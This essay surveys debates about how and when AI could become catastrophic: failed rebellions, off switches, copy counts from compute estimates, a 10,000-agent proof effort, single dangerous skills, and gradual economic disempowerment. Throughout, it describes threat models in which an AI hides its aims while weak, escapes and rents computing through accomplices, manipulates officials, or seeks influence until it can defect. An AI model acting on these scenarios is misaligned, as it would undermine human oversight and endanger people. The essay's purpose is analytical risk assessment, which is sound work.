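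This has held up less well than the point about flaws. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, one participant argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in every relevant area to conquer the world, and thought this very unlikely because it is very unlikely for a human. Another replied that people improve in a few areas at a time, while GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at almost everything. The general models that METR and Epoch AI examined in 2026 continue that trend. Specialised tools may still beat a general model at particular tasks, but the model can use them, much as a person uses a calculator, so their existence is not evidence of how clever the model is.

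### What a failed attack would change

If an AI attacked and lost, titotal expects that people would learn what kind of plan to watch for, which would make the next attempt harder. They would also put more money and effort into safety and have better evidence about how safety measures fail, so the next AI would be more likely to have acceptable aims.

Titotal illustrates this with invented odds. Each AI has a one in a million chance of being friendly and a one in a billion chance of being able to take over the world, so almost every AI is hostile but too weak to win. Most might wait, but even a few open rebellions would lead people to inspect the rest and uncover more plots. Governments would then ban the design responsible, or at least regulate it heavily. In the next round, the odds of friendliness rise to one in a thousand, and after a major advance in safety they reach one in two. Friendly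 AIs can then help build more friendly AIs and guard against hostile ones.

The chance that an AI could take over stays at one in a billion throughout because titotal assumes that better monitoring cancels out the extra computing power. The argument depends mostly on that assumption. titotal also treats each AI as an independent chance of takeover, but AIs gain ability in generations. If one model could take over the world, every copy of it could, and its successor probably could too. A new model could therefore be dangerous even after a billion harmless ones, though the earlier models might have prompted people to prepare for it.

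People also have to draw the right lesson from a warning. Titotal thinks the public would react fiercely to even one deliberate murder by a rebelling AI. One reader replies that societies did not respond sensibly to Covid. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 partly tested titotal's prediction. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down, which is the sort of reaction titotal predicts, but an appeal for restraint is much weaker than a ban on a design.

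Even a prompt response could go wrong. A developer might train an AI to stop the behaviour that gave it away, and end up with one that has the same aim but hides it better. Other AIs could also learn from the failed attack which methods defenders recognise. Failed attacks would probably help defenders on balance, since it is hard to defend against a danger that nobody believes in. How much they helped would depend on how many people each one killed and how much time passed before the next.

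### Whether people could switch it off

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made a related forecast in a comment on Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024). He gave better than even odds that the first software AIs slightly smarter than humans would be relatively safe and highly controllable, because they would have no bodies and no legal rights. He argued that people could unplug an AI that went rogue, so developers could test very capable AIs at length without worrying much about catastrophic retaliation. He still allowed for localised disasters when such AIs ran large projects.

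Barnett (2024) repeated part of the forecast that December in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Barnett expects large numbers of AI agents that can plan and act independently within roughly a decade. Some will have goals that people do not share, but these agents will probably arrive before AI overwhelmingly surpasses human ability, so at first they will be unable to take over the world by force, cause human extinction or radically accelerate science. Barnett proposes giving them legal freedoms while they are still weak, so that they have less reason to deceive people.

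If the agents of 2026 count as the first of this kind, the forecast has held up on takeover and extinction but looks less accurate about science, given METR's findings about AI research and the year's results in mathematics.

An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to use it. A hospital or bank that runs on an AI will hesitate to turn it off on suspicion alone, and unplugging one data centre does not remove copies elsewhere. An AI that knows it would lose a confrontation also has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims. Its weakness makes testing safe but could also make a reassuring result less informative. Developers would still learn a great deal about what the AI can do, and might catch less careful systems misbehaving, but good behaviour under test would not settle how a stronger version would behave.

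### How much power intelligence brings

Grace doubts that more intelligence brings proportionately more power. People tend to compare an AI with an individual human and then expect it to achieve what only societies achieve. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace therefore sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together.

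An AI's owners would probably sell its labour and keep the money, so it could make everyone else richer without gaining any power. The owners may also prefer a less capable program supervised by a person if they cannot tell what the more capable AI's goals are.

Evidence from human society also supports this view. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage but far too small to let them dominate the world. Elected politicians are only a little cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans may be too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 rating points, and amateurs play perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving at random,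 so differences between people are large on that scale.

But an AI could work day and night at many times human speed and make thousands of copies of itself, which even the cleverest person cannot do. Davidson's estimate allowed for about 100 million copies. A hundred thousand copies working together would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Grace agrees that the total matters. AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Between these extremes, the danger depends largely on how much of the work serves the AI's own aims. If nearly all of it goes into tasks that people set, little may be left for plotting.

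Extra ability also has limits. No machine can do better at noughts and crosses than a careful human, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in most of the skills that matter, but doesn't consider it obvious. The limits offer the least protection in contests, such as a struggle for power, where a small advantage can be enough to win.

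Grace also applies the usual argument for catastrophe to corporations. They can do far more than any individual, and they pursue goals that differ from those of humanity as a whole. The argument seems to imply that they will end human control of the world, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. Corporations may be manageable because they consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. Grace accepts that such a difference between corporations and AI might rescue the argument, but thinks its defenders need to say so. If employees do restrain corporations in this way, replacing them with AI would weaken the restraint.

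Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good argument that it is overwhelmingly likely. These doubts are mainly about how quickly AI would gain power, and in several of Grace's scenarios AI could still take control in the long run.

### Testing the view against 2026

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Some evidence emerged in 2026 on the simpler claim that AI becomes catastrophic as soon as it surpasses the best humans at hard intellectual work.

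In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who deserves credit for the method. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Nothing close to ten million deaths followed, and people did not lose control of the world.

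Mathematics is a good place to look for an AI that surpasses all of humanity, because an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician can overtake everyone at once. Grace gives the example of a problem slightly too hard for the best mathematician alive, which society as a whole cannot solve either. Weapons projects differ because a hundred thousand ordinary engineers can do what no genius could do alone. However, the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort weakens Grace's comparison with a single clever person. It took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but the effort was closer to that of a large institute than a lone genius.

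How much these results should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance that AI of this ability would cause a catastrophe within three months was badly wrong, while someone who gave a 5 percent chance has little to revise, because they already thought a catastrophe was unlikely. The results are strong evidence against the idea that exceptional ability in a demanding field is dangerous by itself, but they have little bearing on MIRI's argument, which is about AI that is far better than people at practically everything.

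The test also leaves out most of the obstacles that sceptics describe. A mathematician, or an AI, can find a proof by thought and calculation alone, and a computer can check it. A failed attempt uses only computing time. Nobody is trying to stop the work, and it doesn't require discovering hidden facts in a laboratory or a rival's headquarters. AI's success in mathematics is therefore compatible with Ball's and titotal's claim that taking power is a much harder kind of problem, but it doesn't show that the obstacles would stop an AI that tried to overcome them.

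The agents were also working on a task that people had given them, and proving a theorem requires no access to a power grid or a biological laboratory. Their behavior doesn't show how dangerous a system would be if it had the same ability, a harmful aim and wider access, or if it had less mathematical talent and more skill at deception. Three months is also too short to rule out an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity.

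Titotal and Ball both expect serious danger from malicious people who use AI. Titotal considers them a much greater threat than an AI that rebels, and Ball thinks some malicious uses could well be catastrophic. A person who wants to cause a disaster already has the aim and can supply some of the access, so the AI only has to provide the ability the person lacks.

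## The view that roughly human-level AI is already enough

The sceptics mostly compare humanity with a single AI. That comparison favours humanity, because no single person, however clever, could take over the world. But a company that has trained one AI can run many copies of it. Some people therefore think that AI could become dangerous at about the human level, because the copies' numbers, speed and coordination could make up for their lack of superhuman intelligence.

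Even MIRI, which did much to popularise the intelligence explosion, does not say that one must happen before AI becomes dangerous. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) explain that MIRI used the idea to answer people who thought AI could never far surpass humans. They still think self-improvement would take AI well beyond people. But they say the first general AI might be too messy to understand and improve itself, yet still able to invent something that kills everyone, such as nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines). One reader replied that MIRI's predecessor had actually planned to build a self-improving AI, so the idea was more than a way to answer sceptics. That is a fair correction to the history, but it doesn't affect the argument that AI could become dangerous before an explosion.

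Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to argue that AI could be dangerous even if it couldn't do things that no human laboratory has managed, such as inventing nanotechnology.

### A population of ordinary experts

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. "Defeat" means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The essay sets motive aside by supposing that, for some odd reason, people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and considers whether the AIs would win.

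Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could use the same chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. The copies could do highly paid work, such as software engineering or financial trading, and their earnings would pay for more chips. Some could also research how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth, who live on another planet and are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if nobody on the other planet could travel here.

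One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this works only if the AIs side with their owners. If they prefer to cooperate with one another, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of people. His argument therefore relies heavily on AIs cooperating, but two AIs whose aims conflict with humanity's may also have aims that conflict with each other's, and one might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it. Cooperation is easier to imagine between copies of one model, which would probably have similar aims.

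Karnofsky thinks running only a few human-level AIs might not be safer, because a lot of computing power would be left that no other AI was competing for. A single escaped AI could rent some of it through human accomplices, make money and multiply. Plenty of such computing power exists now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing takes place outside the top laboratories. But this AI would start with no advantage in numbers. It would first have to escape, find accomplices and avoid notice, so the argument depends as much on its gaining access to computing power as on numbers.

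### How many copies there could be

The calculation behind the hundreds of millions is short. Let T be the number of computing operations used to train an AI, and c the number that one copy performs in a year. The computing that trained the AI could then run N copies for a year, where

N = T / c.

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Cotra on when AI might transform the world, choosing figures that fit an arrival around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Running a copy for a year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, therefore takes about 3.2 × 10^21 operations (c), so the operations used in training could run a little over 300 million copies for a year (N). That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies run around the clock, so each works as many hours as about four employees.

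Training runs in 2026 are much smaller than that. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of this year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train. However, a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest ones may have taken more.

The computation needed to run a model is also lower. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It also estimates that a person thinks at a rate equivalent to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over eight a second. A copy running at this pace around the clock for a year would produce about 260 million tokens. On these estimates, 10^26 operations could run between 600,000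 and 4 million copies for that year.

However, a model's token may accomplish less than the same amount of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The number of copies is far smaller if each has to finish tasks as fast as a person does, rather than just think as fast.

| Assumptions | Training (T) | One copy for a year (c) | Copies (N) |
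|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures for about 2036 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^21 | about 300 million |
| 2026, thinking at a human pace | 10^26 | 3 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 | 600,000 to 4 million |
| 2026, finishing software tasks at a human pace | 10^26 | 9 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^21 | 20,000 to 1 million |

These numbers are rough. The training figure comes from Anthropic's models, and the figure for running compute comes from an older OpenAI model. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the biggest models of 2026 use around a trillion of their weights for each token. That would mean about two trillion operations per token and would reduce the middle row to about 200,000 copies, although a model of that size may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

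The formula has held up less well than its inputs because it uses the computing power of one training run to represent all that a developer has, and developers now have far more than that. Epoch AI estimated that the chips on which OpenAI was running its models in autumn 2025 could perform about 10^25 operations a day, or 10^26 in ten days. It estimated that those chips were equivalent to 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Each digital worker is equivalent to a person working eight hours a day, but only on tasks the models can already do, and no AI could yet do everything a remote worker can. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, working around the clock, would be equivalent to roughly a billion such workers, so Epoch AI's central estimate is more than a hundred times smaller. Seven million is over three times the staff of the world's largest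 employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce.

Such an AI might be expensive to run at first. Recent models get better results by thinking for longer, and Greenblatt pointed out in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that this could greatly reduce the number of copies a developer can run. Suppose a developer has computing power worth $15 million an hour, a human expert costs $300 an hour, and an equivalent AI costs ten times as much. The developer can then run 5,000 AIs at once. Each works about four times as many hours as a person, so together they do the work of about 20,000 experts, which is the workforce of a large company rather than a large country.

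Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million, and in the comments Greenblatt thought it plausible that costs would fall sharply within three months. But by then the same chips could also run AIs substantially better than any human expert. This is a problem for Karnofsky's scenario because it suggests that hundreds of millions of merely human-level AIs might never exist, since some AIs would be superhuman by the time AI labour was that abundant.

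### What ten thousand agents did

Large numbers help only if the copies can work together. The Navier–Stokes run of September 2026 is the best public evidence that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided agents into groups whose members could message one another. Staff asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that the equations can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on.

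The 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. On average, each agent sent a message roughly every twenty minutes and produced about 41 tokens a second, five times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. If each token is worth as much as a token of human thought, the run contained over 2,000 working years of thought. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, the estimate falls to roughly 65 to 650 years.

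It was also cheap. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $7 per hour of agent work.

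But people managed the project. They chose the problem, reassigned the agents and encouraged groups to try different approaches. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had this kind of guidance. So the run shows that thousands of agents can be useful on one problem under human direction, but not that they could organise such an effort on their own, let alone in secret.

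It is also hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. The agents used a new model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and there was no trial of a smaller team on the same problem. A few hundred agents might have found the proof a week or two later, or 10,000 copies of an older model might never have found it.

### Whether a million copies are still "human-level"

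The 2022 post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* considers "ems", hypothetical simulations of a human brain on a computer. Copies of one person would have the same values, so they might cooperate unusually well. They could also run very fast and test drugs and brain surgery on spare copies of themselves. The post's guess is that AIs with similar advantages could kill everyone if they took control of their own servers, even if they never became much smarter than people. Others hope that human-level AI will be fairly safe and that researchers can learn from it how to give later systems acceptable aims.

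A reader objected that an AI that does the work of all humanity, at the speed of a computer and with perfect coordination, is already a superintelligence, not a human-level AI. The reader added that the first human-level AI might think fifty times more slowly than a person, and could stay that slow for decades.

The point about speed looks weaker after the Navier–Stokes run, though a fast model can still take a long time if it needs a great many tokens. The point about the name is right. A population of copies that can do a century of a university's work in a week is superhuman at most things people want a university to do, even if no single copy is. "Human-level" describes each copy and "superintelligence" describes the population, so someone who says the danger starts at human level and someone who says it starts far above may expect the same thing to happen.

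Part of the disagreement is about more than wording. If catastrophe requires an AI that thinks more deeply than any person, someone has to invent it first. But if many human-level AIs are enough, a developer that already has one only has to buy more chips, which could take months and would not look like a breakthrough. The remedies also differ, because a limit on chips would hold back a population of AIs but do little against the kind of superintelligence that Byrnes expects to fit on a gaming graphics card.

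People also disagree about whether many ordinary minds can match an exceptional one. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, raises the question of whether enough undergraduates with enough time could achieve anything that von Neumann could, and leaves it open. The answer probably depends on the task. Breaking into thousands of companies or running thousands of frauds divides easily into separate jobs, but developing a new scientific theory may not. Much of what an AI would need to do to gain power seems closer to the frauds than to the theory, which supports the human-level view. However, a plot with more participants offers more chances to catch one of them, and copies that share a blind spot will all make the same mistake.

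One reader of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* thought that even a single AI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person, but motives unlike any human's, could plausibly kill everyone without copying or improving itself. This reader found little reassurance in history, because hardly anyone with those abilities has ever patiently tried to wipe out humanity, and advances in biotechnology make the attempt easier every year. Another reader noted that some people like that have tried to wipe out particular groups and very few have succeeded, but a third found it more worrying that any had.

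### A single dangerous skill

An AI might not have to match people at most things to be dangerous. Superintelligence worries people because it is assumed to have whatever abilities a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, as Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Sotala concentrates on three of these crucial capabilities that could do major damage: manipulating people, attacking computer systems and making biological weapons. There are probably others that nobody has thought of.

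This is a good answer to critics who say that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many dimensions. The AI only needs to be good at the dangerous ones. Some ways of causing a catastrophe need no exceptional ability. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons.

Like titotal, Sotala also thinks an AI might attack while its chances of winning are poor, because a rival might otherwise move first. The AI might want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs, rather than world domination.

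Sotala calls one version of this "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak systems rebel and several cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala and titotal agree about how the AIs would behave and that most would lose, but disagree about how much harm a losing AI could do and what would follow. Titotal expects people to learn from the first attack and become safer. Sotala worries that a catastrophe would weaken institutions and make it harder to plan and cooperate, so that the next AI to get out of control would do more damage. Either could happen, depending on the scale of the attack. People would probably build better defences after an attack that killed a few hundred, but might be unable to after one that killed a hundred million.

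The AI also needs access, but its developers may provide it. They might set the AI free to make a profit, to commit a crime, because they believe it deserves freedom, or because they are confident it is safe. Somebody close to death might release an AI in desperation. An AI officially confined to giving advice could even run a company in practice, if its advice had always been right and no manager dared to ignore it.

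### Which skill comes first

*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Mennen, 2017) argues that AI could become good at taking power before it becomes good at designing AI. Tasks vary widely in how hard they are for AI compared with people, and in 2017 AI could not yet do AI research well. Mennen saw no strong reason to think that taking power would be the harder of the two. An AI that was only moderately superhuman in some areas might notice a weakness that no person would think of, or be especially good at a kind of engineering other than AI design.

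An AI might also decide against starting an intelligence explosion. If it can't be sure that a more intelligent successor would share its aims, it has the same problem with its successor that people have with it. Mennen thought this problem was unlikely to stop an AI with an explicit description of what it wants, but would be more of an obstacle for one without. Today's models have no such description, because they learn their behaviour from examples.

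The evidence since then goes mostly against Mennen's ordering. AI is already speeding up AI research, while nobody has seen it come close to taking power. Developers can use trial and error to train models to program, but have no comparable way to train them to run a country. Models also help build their successors when people tell them to, so any reluctance hasn't been much of an obstacle. Still, finding flaws in software is a programming skill, so the ability to break into computer systems may grow alongside the ability to do AI research. The order could then depend on how far hacking alone would get an AI toward taking power.

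If an AI became able to take power before an intelligence explosion, Mennen thinks people would have a better chance. Its lead over them would be smaller, so its attempt would be more likely to fail. Containing it would be worth trying, whereas Mennen considers containment pretty much hopeless after an explosion. Slower progress would also make the danger easier to see coming, and several AIs might become able to defeat humanity without being able to defeat each other. Catastrophe may not require an explosion, but ordinary precautions would be a good deal more useful without one.

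### A scenario without the science fiction

Many people dismiss the danger because the stories about it depend on improbable inventions, so Nintil tried to describe how an AI could be dangerous without them. The essay's scenario excludes advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and any scientific discovery that would greatly empower an AI. The AI is only as persuasive as the best human con artist. Its advantages are speed, memory and planning.

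To show how much these could add up to, Nintil imagines a Google whose employees are telepathic, remember everything they want to, and think a hundred times faster than normal. The real Google loses much effort to meetings, misunderstandings and staff turnover, while this version would lose almost none. According to the essay, such a company would be enough to threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

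In some of the short scenarios that follow, the AI steals information about officials and uses it to attack a country's military leadership or gain access to its weapons. In others, it hires people online to carry out physical tasks, or sets up a company under a false identity and has its staff build robots. Humans could do every step, and criminals have already done some of them. The AI's advantage is that it can make and carry out a very large number of complicated plans at once.

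But the exercise assumes the AI's harmful aim and much of its access, leaving only its ability in question. Nintil assumes that safety research has failed and gives the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. By the time the scenarios begin, every safeguard has failed and the AI has copied itself across one or two data centres. Nintil acknowledges this and makes no claim about whether AIs with other goals would be dangerous. Karnofsky's essay also sets motive aside. Together, the essays make a reasonable case that an AI of this kind could do enormous damage if it aimed to cause harm. They provide no evidence on how likely anyone is to build an AI with such an aim, or whether ordinary precautions would keep it off the servers it needs.

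Nintil's AI is also more capable than a human. Nintil defines it as having a far more accurate picture of the world than any person, at least in the areas that matter for a conflict, and suggests imagining it as a hundred times faster. The example is therefore open to the same objection as the colony of ems.

Even with these assumptions, Nintil argues that the AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots to act in the physical world. It doubts that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and experts on the spot. An AI that still depended on people would also have a reason not to start with a deadly pandemic. It might threaten one instead, or wait until it had a base of its own. This reason would not apply to an AI that wanted everyone dead and did not care about surviving.

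### Why rules name particular abilities

If one skill can be enough for a catastrophe, a rule that applies only once a system is generally as capable as a human could come too late. Proposals to control AI therefore often name particular abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restricting the release of weights for models with advanced skills in virology or cyberattack. It recommends that governments test whether a model could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or make it much easier for experts to do so. A virologist with a legitimate need could still use the model after an identity check. The plan addresses superintelligence separately, by having states threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing towards it.

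Specific abilities are also easier to test for than AGI. Experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so a company could argue for years about whether it had built it. Testers can find out whether a model helps novices through the difficult steps of growing a virus by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. People can also act on a specific result, whereas they wouldn't know what to do after learning that a model is "generally intelligent". If the model helps with viruses, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully, and if it finds flaws in software, programmers can start fixing them.

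The amount of computing used in training is even easier to measure, and a developer knows it before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators keep updating thresholds based on this amount and combine them with other measures. Updates are needed because a limit of 10^26 operations would miss frontier models if, as the latest figures suggest, they can be trained with less. As backslashN points out, this is also a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring the largest groups of chips.

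Lists of abilities also have gaps. A list can include only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a model that falls just short of the limit in several skills might be more dangerous than one that exceeds it in a single skill. Testing one agent for an afternoon shows little about what 10,000 of them could do in 88 hours. A threshold that accounted for the human-level view would have to specify how many copies the testers run, for how long, and whether the copies can communicate with one another.

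## The view that danger comes from AI's role in the economy

Other researchers worry more about gradual disempowerment, in which people voluntarily hand over their work and decisions to AI, usually for good reasons. Unlike the scenarios so far, this wouldn't involve an attack by an AI or a person. It also wouldn't require an intelligence explosion or an AI that wanted power.

Sotala sketched a version called the gradual takeover. In this scenario, organisations hand functions over to narrow programs until they depend on them, and later upgrades turn some of those programs into general AI. Everyone knows that letting AIs run things is risky, but by then people have built a lot around them, and the AIs make money and, for now, are very good at giving people what they want.

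*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well largely because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, that need would disappear, and votes and consumer choices might not be enough to keep economies and governments serving human interests.

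### From a cheaper tool to a dependent company

Suppose a supermarket chain employs 200 buyers, who choose what to stock and negotiate with farms. The chain lets an AI order the milk. The AI costs a tenth as much as the buyers it replaced and wastes less milk, so the chain lets it order the vegetables too. Managers can still check the orders and go back to human buyers if they dislike the results.

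Rival chains then have to follow, because a chain that keeps all its buyers on staff must charge more or earn less. Competition also pushes chains to supervise less, because a manager who reads every order slows down a system whose main advantage is speed. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can copy a good AI to every branch, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for their staff, and few such requirements apply to AI.

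Next, people lose skill and bargaining power. Students don't train as buyers if they expect the job to vanish, and companies stop paying to train them. This can begin before AI can do the whole job, and it makes companies more likely to switch to AI because experienced buyers become scarce. The buyers who remain gain little by threatening to strike.

After ten years the chain no longer employs any buyers, and its suppliers' AIs expect an answer within seconds. The directors could still switch the system off, but the shelves would soon be empty. Christiano described the same problem for a whole economy in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they have no other way to get it done. If they tried to reverse the change, the AIs, which would be doing almost everything in the world, would oppose it and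 could stop them.

One supermarket's dependence on AI gives its customers cheaper food and is not a catastrophe. The argument holds only if most industries come to depend on AI at about the same time. When machines took over weaving and arithmetic, people moved to work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly every mental task. It would have to offer employers better value than workers do at almost everything people do, though it would not have to be smarter than the best scientists. If AI did only half of all office work, people would still have plenty of bargaining power.

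Wages might not give much warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. About 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 6 percent, workers as a group would earn as much as before, but their spending would make up a far smaller part of demand, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even a comfortable but permanent loss of influence as an enormous loss of human potential, though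 someone who counts only deaths would disagree.

The weakest step in the argument is from companies that use AI to an economy that AI controls. As Grace pointed out, an AI's earnings normally go to its owner, so the first result might be a few very powerful people. That could be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners may be unable to oversee work that is so large in scale and so fast, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This is plausible if the owner never looks at the business, but an owner who can still fire the AI has more control than they acknowledge, at least until firing it would ruin the company.

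### Why voters might not stop it

Voting might not be enough to stop this, since governments listen to citizens partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive in the same way. If AI also replaced the police and the army, the government would no longer have to worry that officers or soldiers might refuse orders.

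An attempt to fix the economy could make this worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would be poor, but citizens would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on their work. Pensioners are a counterexample, as they do little paid work and still get a great deal from democratic governments because they vote. But pensioners have never had to rely on their votes in a country where nobody else had any bargaining power either, so it is hard to know how far the example extends.

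Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes people losing control because AI pursues whatever is easy to measure. Developers can train an AI by trial and error to reduce reported crimes, because they soon see the result, but they can't easily do the same for actual crimes. An AI that runs a police force might therefore discourage complaints and hide its failures. An AI that helps write laws might learn to make voters feel that the government has dealt with a problem.

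For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, which has the same fault. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

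The second half of *What failure looks like* describes something closer to a conventional takeover. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as being useful is the best way to gain influence. Once people can no longer manage without automated systems, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes many of these systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking ones stop cooperating. Both halves assume that developers have failed to make AI try to do what people want, but only the second involves systems that seek influence. In it, the economy gives AI the access it would otherwise have to steal. Christiano also thought that people who dealt well with small failures might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them. This is a problem for titotal's hope that failed attacks will teach people to defend themselves.

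Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the slide. But people react to what they expect a technology to do, as well as to what it has done. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of AI could cause a major social conflict before AI can replace most workers. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

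Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend money influencing governments and public opinion, and AI-assisted surveillance to make protest less effective. Most of this applies when people have already lost much of their leverage, whereas the conflict Jedlička describes would start while they still had it. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on how early people become alarmed. A conflict could also do serious harm itself, and a government afraid of losing might hand more of its security over to AI.

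### Whether growth would give a warning

If AI transforms the economy before it becomes dangerous, anyone who follows economic statistics should be able to see the danger coming. Christiano has argued that events will follow roughly this order, because people will do the tasks that AI can't.

Suppose a product takes 100 equally long tasks, and AI does its share in almost no time. When AI can do 5 of the tasks, people do the other 95, and output per person rises by about 5 percent. When AI can do 15, it rises by about 18 percent. At 50 tasks, output per person has doubled; at 90, it is ten times the original level; and at 95, it is twenty times. Output rises very steeply towards the end, but the economy has already changed radically before AI does the last few tasks.

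In 2018, Christiano turned this idea into a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At a more normal 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. If he is right, people will live through an unprecedented boom before growth becomes explosive.

Yudkowsky disagreed in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, where he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons was that regulation and bureaucracy limit output more than technology does. Governments could already raise output a great deal by letting people build more houses, but they don't, and the laws that stop people from building would stop AIs too. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when the rest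 of the delay is paperwork. Regulation would not slow an AI that is trying to take power, because it would act without permission.

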